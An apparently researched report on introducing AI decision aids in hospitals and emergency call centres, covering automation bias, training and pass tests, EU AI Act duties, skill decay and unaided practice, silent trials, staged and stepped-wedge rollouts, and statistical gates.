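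Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that contradicted it. When the researchers questioned them, four of the five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. A trainer who only watches whether trainees open the right screens would have passed all five, so it is better to ask trainees what the readings showed.

Both experiments used students and a simulated aid, and no lives were at risk. The finding that experiencing a failure works better than being warned about one is plausible for hospitals and control rooms, but the percentages probably don't apply there.

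### Why a general course gives weak protection

Many of the Berlin students who received only a warning, in effect a very short course in AI literacy, still missed faults or followed wrong advice. Longer courses have not clearly done better. In the Pakistani trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Hayden and colleagues gave their medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do before the chatbot exercise, but some students' diagnoses were still less accurate after the exercise than before it.

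A general course teaches operators that the tool will sometimes be wrong, but not when. An operator who knows that a tool is right in 99 cases out of 100 still has no reason to doubt its answer in the case in front of them.

Neither study compared people who had taken a literacy course with people who hadn't, so neither proves that such courses are useless. Literacy training could also reduce under-reliance, for example by teaching physicians like those in Goh and colleagues' trial to ask a model better questions.

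*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic about training in general, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It finds the bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. Manzey helped run both Berlin experiments, and their results are compatible with that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated. Practice with failures made errors less common, but some trainees still made them.

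### Answering first, and giving reasons

Because training wears off and people get busy, some designers make checking the AI part of the task. The simplest way is to have operators record their own judgement before the tool shows its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design with 199 online participants, along with two others that made people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an organisation that chooses by staff satisfaction may pick a less effective design.

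Evidence from clinicians is less clear. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis did slightly worse than those who saw it first, though both groups did better than clinicians without AI. The clinicians with AI received the targeted training and the new workflow together, so the trial can't separate the two effects, though Maw and colleagues cite it as evidence that training and workflow matter.

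Answering first also keeps operators practising the judgement they need to catch errors, and it gives the organisation a record it can use to calculate how often they accept wrong advice and reject right advice. Answering first doesn't suit every tool. A call-taker can't finish listening before a live transcript appears, though they can type the address they heard before looking at the transcript.

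A stricter design makes operators write a reason for accepting the tool's answer. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this. It might make operators look for evidence, but on a busy shift they might just write "agree with AI" repeatedly. It seems most worthwhile for a few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a patient home.

### The trial of warning cues

Another approach is to warn operators about particular cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this in a randomised trial with 72 physicians. According to the trial's registry entry, participants had to have at least 10 hours of structured training with ChatGPT or a similar model, including hands-on practice.

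Each physician evaluated six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues. The first cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that physicians would know roughly what to expect. The second rated each recommendation with a numerical accuracy score and a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived this rating by averaging scores from three language models from different families.

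Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning against an expert rubric. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). In the earlier Pakistani trial, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points after adjustment. If the errors had a similar effect in this trial, the cues offset roughly half of it, although the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

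The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and faulty recommendations. If the cues helped only in the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. If the cues also made physicians reject some good advice, the gain in the cases with errors was larger. Physicians saw both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial whether the benchmark figure helped. Skitka's results suggest that it may not have helped much, since people still followed an aid when they had a low opinion of it.

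The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. If a researcher changes a correct recommendation into a wrong one, the other three models may well disagree with it, because they would have given the original answer. ChatGPT's own mistakes are more likely in cases that are hard for all language models, where the other three could make the same mistake and the light could be green. A trial with naturally occurring errors would test this.

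### When the warning is wrong

Suppose a warning system flags 80% of a tool's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. How useful its warnings are depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong:

| Outputs that are wrong | Warnings per 1,000 cases | Warnings that are correct | Wrong outputs without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 450 | 89% | 100 |
| 10% | 170 | 47% | 20 |
| 1% | 107 | 7% | 2 |

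So with an accurate tool, more than nine in ten warnings would be false. Staff would soon learn to ignore them, or would start rejecting correct advice. The designers could make the warnings rarer, but more errors would then go unflagged.

A missing warning can do harm too, as it did in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment. A green light beside a wrong diagnosis might have the same effect. The Berlin results suggest that operators need practice with failures of the warning system as well as failures of the tool, including cases where the light is green but the diagnosis is wrong.

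Checking also takes time. If an operator spends two minutes on each warning, the 170 warnings in the middle row take 5.7 hours per 1,000 cases. Having operators record their own answer first, at 20 seconds a case, takes about as long. Two minutes may be acceptable for a diagnosis on a ward round, but on an emergency call it could delay the ambulance. A call centre would do better with a check that takes a few seconds, such as reading back the address, and should time that check before making it compulsory.

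### What European law requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with what operators should know, but in December 2026 only Article 4, on AI literacy, applies. When it began to apply in February 2025, it required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this requirement. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still take account of their staff's experience and training, the setting, and the people on whom they use the tool.

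The Act defines AI literacy broadly, as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks (reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). A hospital could probably comply with a short online module. National authorities gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a country can begin enforcement in practice only once it has set up its authority.

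The stronger duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that work. *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets those people understand its limits, detect unexpected behaviour and remain aware of automation bias.

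The Digital Omnibus postponed both duties without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include emergency call triage and safety components in critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

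The exceptions are wide. A tool already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a polyp detector in 2027 and never have to follow Article 26 when using it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The Commission can also limit the provider's duties under Article 14 for some products if other EU law protects people equally well, but it cannot use this power to limit duties under Article 26.

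*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Another problem is that Article 14 asks for awareness of automation bias, yet many of the students in Berlin followed the aid even though they knew it could fail. Article 26 is more promising because it requires competence, which an organisation can test.

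### A course for emergency call-takers

The following course is for experienced call-takers whose centre is about to introduce an AI tool that transcribes calls live and drafts incident summaries. It takes 11 hours, spread over at least three days, and everyone completes it before using the tool on real calls.

| Part | Hours | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided check | 1 | 20 recorded calls with the tool off, to the centre's usual standard | Judgement |
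| General literacy | 0.5 | What the tool does, who is responsible, how to report an error | Weak evidence of protection, but the EU requires some measures |
| Known weaknesses | 1.5 | Recordings beside their wrong transcripts: long pauses, accents, similar street names | Judgement |
| Failure practice | 4 | 60 simulated calls, 12 with errors, with the right answers after every 20 | Laboratory experiments with students |
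| Rejection drills | 2 | Reading back the address, correcting the record, alerting a dispatcher who has seen the error, finishing the call by hand | Judgement |
| Pass test | 2 | 60 new calls, 20 with a planted error | Judgement |

The training hours are all based on judgement. Practice in handling the tool's errors gets the most time because it has the best evidence. It should cover wrong words, invented sentences and omissions from the summary, since practice with one kind of error may not help with another. Call-takers type the address they heard before they look at the transcript. Buçinca and colleagues' results support this habit only indirectly. A centre with a call simulator can run the drills as live conversations.

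To pass, a call-taker must catch at least 16 of the 20 planted errors and wrongly change no more than two of the 40 correct outputs. The limit on wrong changes stops people from passing by distrusting everything. For each error, they must also name the evidence against the output and the next step they would take.

The number of errors in the test affects how often a weak call-taker passes. If each error is equally hard to spot, a call-taker who catches 60% of errors in the long run has about a 5% chance of catching at least 16 out of 20, while one who catches 90% has a 96% chance. With only ten errors and a pass mark of eight, the weaker call-taker would pass 17% of the time. A call-taker who wrongly changes 15% of correct outputs has about a 5% chance of meeting the second condition.

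Anyone who fails the test repeats the failure practice and retakes the test with different calls. When the vendor replaces the underlying model, the centre should repeat both the test and the session on known weaknesses, using errors from the new version.

A pass shows that a call-taker can catch errors when a third of the calls contain one. They will probably catch a smaller share on real calls, where errors are rarer and nobody has announced a test. Similarly, the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed more cancers in their normal work than in the laboratory. The centre should therefore not use the test score to estimate how many of the tool's errors its staff will catch.

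## How can operators keep the ability to work without the tool?

Call-takers who can handle calls unaided when their organisation introduces a transcription tool may have lost that ability a year later. Preventing this takes working time, so organisations first have to decide which skills are worth keeping.

Operators need some skills for the fallback, which is how they work when the tool is off or fails. If a transcription tool goes down in the middle of a call, the call-taker has to listen, question and type at the same time. Operators need other skills on every shift to judge the tool's output. A doctor who uses an AI scribe must remember the consultation well enough to notice an invented blood test in the note, but doesn't have to be quick at writing notes. With a polyp detector, one skill serves both purposes, because only a doctor who can search the bowel unaided will find a polyp that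 the detector misses.

Some health leaders think that certain skills can safely lapse. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, made this argument at a health summit (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). He once worried that younger surgeons, trained in laparoscopic surgery (operating through small cuts with a camera) or robotic surgery, would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

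Chehade is right that a skill can lapse if nobody needs it any more. But open surgery was the fallback for laparoscopic surgery, and surgeons did not need it to check whether the new method was working. Operators do need the old skill to check the work of many AI assistants. The switch to laparoscopic surgery also turned out well because surgeons found better ways to handle complications, and hospitals presumably still had older colleagues to call on in the meantime. At the same summit, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills clinicians need to retain. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026) similarly accepts that some deskilling is harmless and asks how much is appropriate, in what contexts and with what safeguards.

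Operators can probably let a skill lapse if they don't need it to judge the tool's output and the organisation has another fallback. For example, a dispatcher who uses a tool to translate Spanish calls may never have spoken Spanish, so the centre needs a telephone interpreter as its fallback rather than practice sessions.

### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice and then tested them again. On average, performance fell by 0.95 standard deviations. It fell more on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than on physical ones (1.15 against 0.75). Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32. An operator whose skill is fading may therefore work at nearly the usual pace while making more mistakes, which makes the loss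 easy to miss.

The results don't give a timetable. The average loss was 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.27 after more than a year. A loss of 1.27 would put an average person at about the 10th percentile of the group's scores just after training, but that figure comes from only three results. Studies with different intervals also used different tasks, which may be why the loss did not grow steadily.

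A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled 1,344 results for skills that involve some movement. It estimates that without practice, people lose half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. But *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers workplace-relevant training, found an average loss of just 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship with time.

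Checking accuracy every six months is therefore only a reasonable first guess. The reviews cover people who stopped doing a task altogether, so staff who still do part of it alongside a tool may lose skill more slowly. About 88% of the data in the 1998 review came from laboratories. Detection tools take over perceptual skills, such as telling a polyp from a fold of bowel, and Arthur and colleagues did not focus on these.

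### What pilots lose first

Airline pilots are a closer comparison because they still supervise the task after a machine takes it over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours.

The pilots could still fly by hand. Without the autopilot or the display that tells them how to steer, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities during the arrival. They had much more trouble without the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves from one step of the route to the next. They lost track of where they were and what came next, although nearly all of them could still operate the older radio navigation equipment. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant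 error, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

The researchers also switched off the fault warnings and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many handled it badly. When the altimeter gave a false reading, 11 of the 16 pilots checked another altimeter, but 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. So at least seven strayed despite checking, though some may have checked too late. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because that practice covered only a few familiar faults.

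Pilots whose minds wandered more often during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills by actively following what the automation does. That is plausible, but better pilots may find it easier to concentrate. The study also had no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so it can't show that automation caused the errors.

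If the same pattern holds for AI assistants, a doctor may still steer the camera smoothly long after they stop searching systematically. A call-taker may type as fast as ever but forget to ask whether anyone else is hurt.

Later evidence is less reassuring about manual control. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, flew the approach less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. A few recent unaided cases may therefore do more to maintain a senior operator's skill than decades of earlier work.

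Pilots can also overestimate their own skill. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they had kept a high degree of skill but flew all five below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate.

### What regulators advise airlines

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises airlines to let pilots practise manual flying on ordinary flights as well as in simulators. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that they fly at least some departures and arrivals by hand from start to finish. The captain should decide when, taking account of weather, traffic and the crew's condition. The guidance also recommends regularly assessing pilots in unexpected situations, because they know the standard exercises too well for those to reveal their underlying skill.

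The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. A hospital that switched off its polyp detector for one patient in ten would be setting such a quota without evidence. But people may practise very little if the choice is left to them. Only two of the 16 pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off.

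Europe's regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), is more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights, but advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots can practise with passengers on board. It also recommends using recorded flight data to watch for less precise flying. Neither regulator's advice is binding.

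Monitoring is meant to make unaided practice safe, but it can also discourage people from practising. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a small survey of airline training managers and chief pilots. Some respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear showing up in the monitoring data, and that many airlines discourage or prohibit hand flying. Doctors might avoid unaided work for the same reason if their results went straight to whoever decides on promotions.

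### Ways to practise

The most direct method is to switch the tool off for part of the normal workload, so that operators practise the whole task under real conditions. Practising under real conditions seems to matter. In the review by Arthur and colleagues, performance fell by 0.94 standard deviations when the later test matched the conditions of training and by 2.07 when it didn't, though only four results came from changed conditions. This method disadvantages the patients or callers who go without the tool's help.

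The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing whether regular practice without an AI tool preserves skill. At a Japanese centre with a detector in half of its rooms, doctors' unaided detection of polyps did not decline. In Poland, unaided detection fell even though doctors worked without the detector nearly half of the time. If that was a loss of skill, even that much practice did not prevent it, and working without the tool in one case in ten might do very little. Part of the problem could be the lack of feedback on missed polyps.

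A gentler version is to delay the tool's output. A polyp detector could wait a few seconds before drawing its box, so the doctor searches first and the patient still gets the tool's help, though the polyp may have left the screen before the box appears. The VietNamNet news article *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?* lists delayed output among the proposed remedies, along with having doctors give their own judgement first, but reports that no clinical trial has shown that any of these remedies prevents deskilling.

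Simulator sessions put no patient at risk. A radiologist can read old scans with the AI's marks hidden, or a doctor can search recorded colonoscopies for known polyps, and both find out immediately what they missed. The main drawback is the staff time this takes. Airport security already depends on this kind of practice. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, describes software that shows baggage screeners harder X-ray images as they improve, and CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, calls computer-based training essential for screeners.

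Casner and colleagues think computer-based simulators could also maintain the cognitive skills that pilots lose. However, Sunjoo Advani, whose company ran the airline survey, warns that simulators are forgiving and lack the fatigue and surprises of real flights. Trials of simulator practice among staff who otherwise work with AI are hard to find.

Airports also plant test cases in live work. Their software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain that many airports use this system, called threat image projection, to measure how well screeners detect threats. It also keeps screeners searching, because it makes rare targets more common and gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real bags. Some of the added images look artificial, though, so a screener may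 find them easier to spot than a real bomb.

A radiology department could do the same with scans on which its AI tool had missed a tumour. Each scan would take a few minutes of a radiologist's time, and the department would need a reliable way to keep the planted scans out of patients' records. The method would not suit colonoscopy, because a polyp can't be planted in a patient, or emergency call-taking, because a fake call would keep a call-taker from a real one. Evans and colleagues planted their mammograms to measure missed cancers, not to preserve skills alongside AI.

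Outage drills prepare the whole team. They show whether anyone notices that the tool has stopped, who tells the others, and how staff catch up afterwards. They also slow the shift or require extra staff, and a drill on live calls puts some callers at risk. They can't replace individual practice. Arthur (2025) studied how teams lose skills and found that a little individual practice did much to maintain team performance, but a little team practice did not do the same for individuals. Published tests of outage drills for AI assistants are hard to find.

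Testing operators periodically without the tool gives them little practice, but it shows who needs more. Results from routine work are too noisy to show this. If a doctor who normally finds adenomas in 28% of patients does 100 unaided colonoscopies in a year, chance alone can move that rate by about nine percentage points either way, which is more than the fall in Poland. Testing doctors on recorded videos with known polyps takes only a few hours and allows them to be compared on the same cases. Researchers have compared unaided performance before and after an AI tool was introduced, but they have not studied whether regular tests help staff keep their skills.

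### What practice costs in 1,000 colonoscopies

Suppose a polyp detector raises the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma by 4.9 percentage points. If a hospital switches the detector off for 100 of its 1,000 colonoscopies so its doctors can practice without it, they will find adenomas in about five fewer patients (100 × 0.049 = 4.9).

Suppose also that doctors who never practise have an adenoma detection rate 6 percentage points lower when they have to work unaided, and that the practice fully prevents this loss. Doctors who practise would then find adenomas in 6 more patients per 100 colonoscopies that would have been unaided anyway, for example because of an outage. The hospital would need about 82 such colonoscopies, or 8% of the total, to make up for the 4.9 patients.

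More generally, if the hospital does a share r of its colonoscopies unaided for practice, the tool adds b points, the skill loss is s points and practice prevents a fraction e of it, then:

break-even share unaided anyway = rb / (se)

| Unaided for practice | Skill loss prevented | Break-even share unaided anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 8.2% |
| 10% | Half | 16.3% |
| 5% | All | 4.1% |
| 2% | All | 1.6% |

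The two main figures come from studies of different doctors and patients. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports the 4.9 points, from a rollout in American veterans' hospitals. The 6-point fall comes from the Polish study, and it is uncertain whether skill loss caused it. The confidence interval for that fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points, would alone put the break-even share in the first row anywhere from about 5% to 31%.

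On these figures, doing one colonoscopy in ten unaided is hard to justify as preparation for outages, because few hospitals with a reliable detector would otherwise do even 8% unaided. Less frequent practice looks easier to justify, but only if it maintains operators' skills, and nobody has shown how much practice is enough.

The calculation changes if fading skill also lowers detection with the tool on, because doctors would then miss more of the polyps that the detector misses. Across 900 aided colonoscopies, preventing a drop of just over half a percentage point in the detection rate would make up for the 4.9 patients, even if the detector never failed (4.9 / 900 = 0.54%). The case for practice may therefore depend more on colonoscopies done with the tool than on the rare days without it.

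### Is it fair to withhold a helpful tool?

The main ethical objection to practice without the tool is that it disadvantages today's patients for the sake of later ones. Dominitz and colleagues point out that patients of doctors with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer found after a colonoscopy. Most adenomas never become cancer, so missing five patients with an adenoma would cause far fewer than five deaths, but some patients could be seriously harmed.

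The objection is weaker where the tool helps less. According to Dominitz and colleagues, earlier studies of polyp detectors in everyday practice generally did not find the benefit that randomised trials had shown. A hospital whose own results show no benefit loses little by switching the detector off.

Hospitals already accept a similar trade-off when they let trainees treat patients under supervision. They can reduce the harm by telling patients, letting them refuse and choosing low-risk cases. But easy cases may be poor practice. In a review of AI and deskilling in medicine, Natali (2025) argues that trainees become experts by working through progressively harder cases under supervision. It therefore seems best to practise hard cases on stored material and, with real patients, to delay the tool's output rather than withhold it. Switching the tool off completely is easiest to defend when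 a second person or a later check can catch what the operator misses.

### What hospitals had in place by late 2026

Diaz (2026) reported in October, in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, that hospitals were adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to Dyrda (2026) in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. The group's president of academic delivery warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills.

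Other policies focus on the software. *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes one at Valley Health System in New Jersey that requires vendors to answer a detailed questionnaire about a model's design, bias, retraining and potential to invent information. An internal task force then assesses the risk. This screening may keep out poor tools, but doctors can still lose skills while using a tool that works well.

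## What stages should an introduction pass through, and when should it stop or go back?

An organisation can introduce an AI tool in five stages: tests on past data, silent mode, advice to a small trained group, wider use, and routine use with monitoring. In silent mode, the tool runs on live cases but the people doing the work can't see its output. A hospital, for example, can use these stages to find out how a tool performs with its own patients and staff. It can't learn that from a vendor's answers to a questionnaire, though they can help it reject a poor tool.

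Before each new stage, the tool must pass a gate, which is a condition the organisation has set in advance. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), which proposes a similar sequence for medical AI, adds that every gate needs named clinical and technical owners, a way to reverse the step and a record of unresolved risks. Without an owner, a pilot can easily become permanent because nobody has the job of ending it.

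### Past data and silent mode

Tests on past data are quick and put nobody at risk. The team runs the tool on stored cases with known outcomes and counts its errors, overall and for each group of patients or callers. But stored cases can differ from live ones in ways that nobody thinks to check. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on past data, then failed in Thailand because poor lighting and slow internet connections made it reject images or time out.

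Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, report a more puzzling failure. Their team in Toronto had built a tool to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on the fifth of the original data held back for testing. When the team ran it silently on new patients between August and December 2020, it classed every kidney as obstructed, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

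The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Allowing for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.84. After retraining, the tool reached 0.92 in another silent trial with 711 kidneys. More testing on the original images could not have revealed the fault, because they were all JPEGs.

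Silent mode also shows whether the tool's output arrives in time to act on. *STEP* (2026), a paper on silent trials in pathology, lists this among the purposes of such trials. A correct sepsis alert helps little if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Silent mode is also the last chance to compare the tool with staff it has not influenced. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that once clinicians act on the tool's advice, they may change the outcome it was predicting.

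But silent mode tests only the tool, so it can't show whether operators will follow wrong advice, reject right advice or stop searching for themselves. It also covers some tools better than others. A sepsis score runs automatically on every patient, whereas a chatbot's answers depend on what the operator types. A polyp detector analyses only what the doctor points the camera at, and doctors may steer differently once boxes appear on the screen. Even technical faults can stay hidden until live use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that slow computers were delaying a tool's advice, which researchers discovered only by watching clinicians at work.

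A claim that a tool has passed a silent trial may also mean little. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and far fewer checked the output against ground truth at the site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reported that, as of February 2026, no formal guidelines for running a silent trial existed, though the CANAIRI project was developing some.

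*Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent mode also raises an ethical problem, because it withholds warnings that might have helped a patient. The team should decide beforehand what to do if the tool flags someone the ward seems to have overlooked. For example, a clinician outside the ward could review the most extreme alerts each day and phone the ward if necessary. The team can count those patients separately so that the calls don't distort the comparison.

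### The first live users

In the next stage, a few operators who have passed the training test receive the advice, and a second person checks their decisions. This is the first chance to see how often operators accept wrong advice, how long checking takes, and whether people get better or more careless with experience.

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), known as DECIDE-AI, lists 27 items that studies at this stage should report. The items came from a consensus process with 151 experts from 18 countries, and cover subjects such as safety, usability, operators' learning curves and changes to the tool during the study. Because DECIDE-AI is about reporting, a study can follow it completely and still be badly designed. It leaves out operators' trust because the experts knew of no accepted way to measure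 it. They did think trust affects how much influence a tool has.

The experts disagreed about whether developers should change a tool in the middle of a study. Vasey and colleagues accept changes at this stage if they are safe and the researchers report them, since the aim is to find and fix problems. In a later trial that compares outcomes, unplanned changes would make it hard to tell which version the result applies to.

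A small group can't reveal everything, because the operators are often volunteers who like the tool, they know someone is watching them, and they handle too few cases to show rare harms or effects on patients' health.

The best-known sequence of stages borrows from drug trials. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes a four-phase framework that Jacqueline You and colleagues published in 2025. Phase 1 tests safety on past data or in silent mode. Phase 2 tests efficacy on live data, with the output still largely hidden from staff. Phase 3 compares the tool with usual care in several settings, and phase 4 is monitoring. As described there, the framework goes almost directly from a hidden tool to broad use, and DECIDE-AI fills this important gap.

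| Stage | Four-phase framework | Most relevant other method |
|---|---|---|
| Past data | Phase 1 | Separate results for each group |
| Silent mode | Phases 1 and 2 | No formal guideline as of February 2026 |
| Small trained group | Barely covered | DECIDE-AI |
| Wider use | Phase 3 | Stepped-wedge rollout |
| Routine use | Phase 4 | Control charts and sampled review |

*Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) sets out an earlier scheme in which the intended users try the tool in phase 2. Phase 3 trials then compare people who have the tool with people who don't, rather than comparing people with the tool working by itself. That is the right comparison for an AI assistant because, unlike a drug, which acts on the patient directly, an assistant can help only through what the operator does with it. An assistant also differs from a drug in that its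 vendor may update it after the trial, while a drug's formula stays the same.

### Why sites should start in random order

In a stepped-wedge rollout, all sites begin without the tool and then adopt it one after another, in random order, until every site has it. Suppose four hospitals introduce stroke-detection software that saves exactly 5 minutes per patient. Treatment is also getting 2 minutes faster every quarter for unrelated reasons, such as better ambulance routes. The table gives the minutes from arrival to treatment, with bold marking the quarters after each hospital started using the software.

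| Hospital | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | **53** | **51** | **49** | **47** |
| B | 60 | 58 | **51** | **49** | **47** |
| C | 60 | 58 | 56 | **49** | **47** |
| D | 60 | 58 | 56 | 54 | **47** |

The bold figures average 49 minutes and the others 58. This 9-minute difference is nearly twice the real saving, because the quarters with the software are mostly later ones, when times were shorter anyway. Comparing hospitals within the same quarter gives the correct saving of 5 minutes every time. If all four hospitals had started in the third quarter, the average would have dropped from 59 minutes to 49, and nobody could have told how much of the drop was due to the software.

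Staggered starts also need a random order. If hospitals choose their own dates, the keenest and best-staffed will probably go first, and they may have been faster anyway. Drawing lots makes early and late starters similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured. With only four hospitals, the draw could still produce unequal groups, but each hospital can also be compared with itself before and after its start.

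*The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (Hemming et al., 2015) describes 17 Dutch nursing homes that each introduced a programme for managing depression on one of five randomly assigned dates. After adjustment for calendar time, the programme reduced the prevalence of depression by 7.3 percentage points (confidence interval 0.9 to 13.7). This staggered design works best when sites differ a lot from one another. If they are similar, an ordinary trial in which only half the sites get the intervention is usually more likely to detect an effect.

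Two studies of stroke software show the benefit of a comparison group. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* describes a region that introduced its tool everywhere at once. Key steps in treatment became faster, but patients' outcomes did not measurably improve. Without a control group, the researchers could only argue that nothing else had changed across the region in that period. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports a trial with 243 patients that randomised groups. Treatment to remove the clot started 11 minutes sooner with the software, and the researchers could attribute the difference to the software with much more confidence.

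A staggered rollout can measure an effect on deaths if it is large enough. The review *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* describes a staggered rollout across 16 American hospitals with 6,848 pneumonia patients, in which the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower after a decision-support tool was introduced. The review calls this trial "cluster-controlled" rather than randomised, so the hospitals may not have received the tool in random order. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is another team's plan for a randomised staggered rollout, which will test whether AI warnings reduce cardiac arrests in hospital.

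Randomly assigned start dates should not override the gates. If the tool does serious harm at the third site, the fourth should not start, even though stopping spoils the trial.

### Setting a gate with numbers

Suppose a hospital wants a limit on serious errors, such as a missed bleed on a brain scan. If the tool makes a serious error with probability p, the chance that it makes none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after n cases without an error, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

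p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when someone reports a complication rate of zero. It works for more than about 30 cases. The earlier figure of 3,000 cases for ruling out an error rate of 0.1% comes from this rule, which also means that after 300 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be about 1%.

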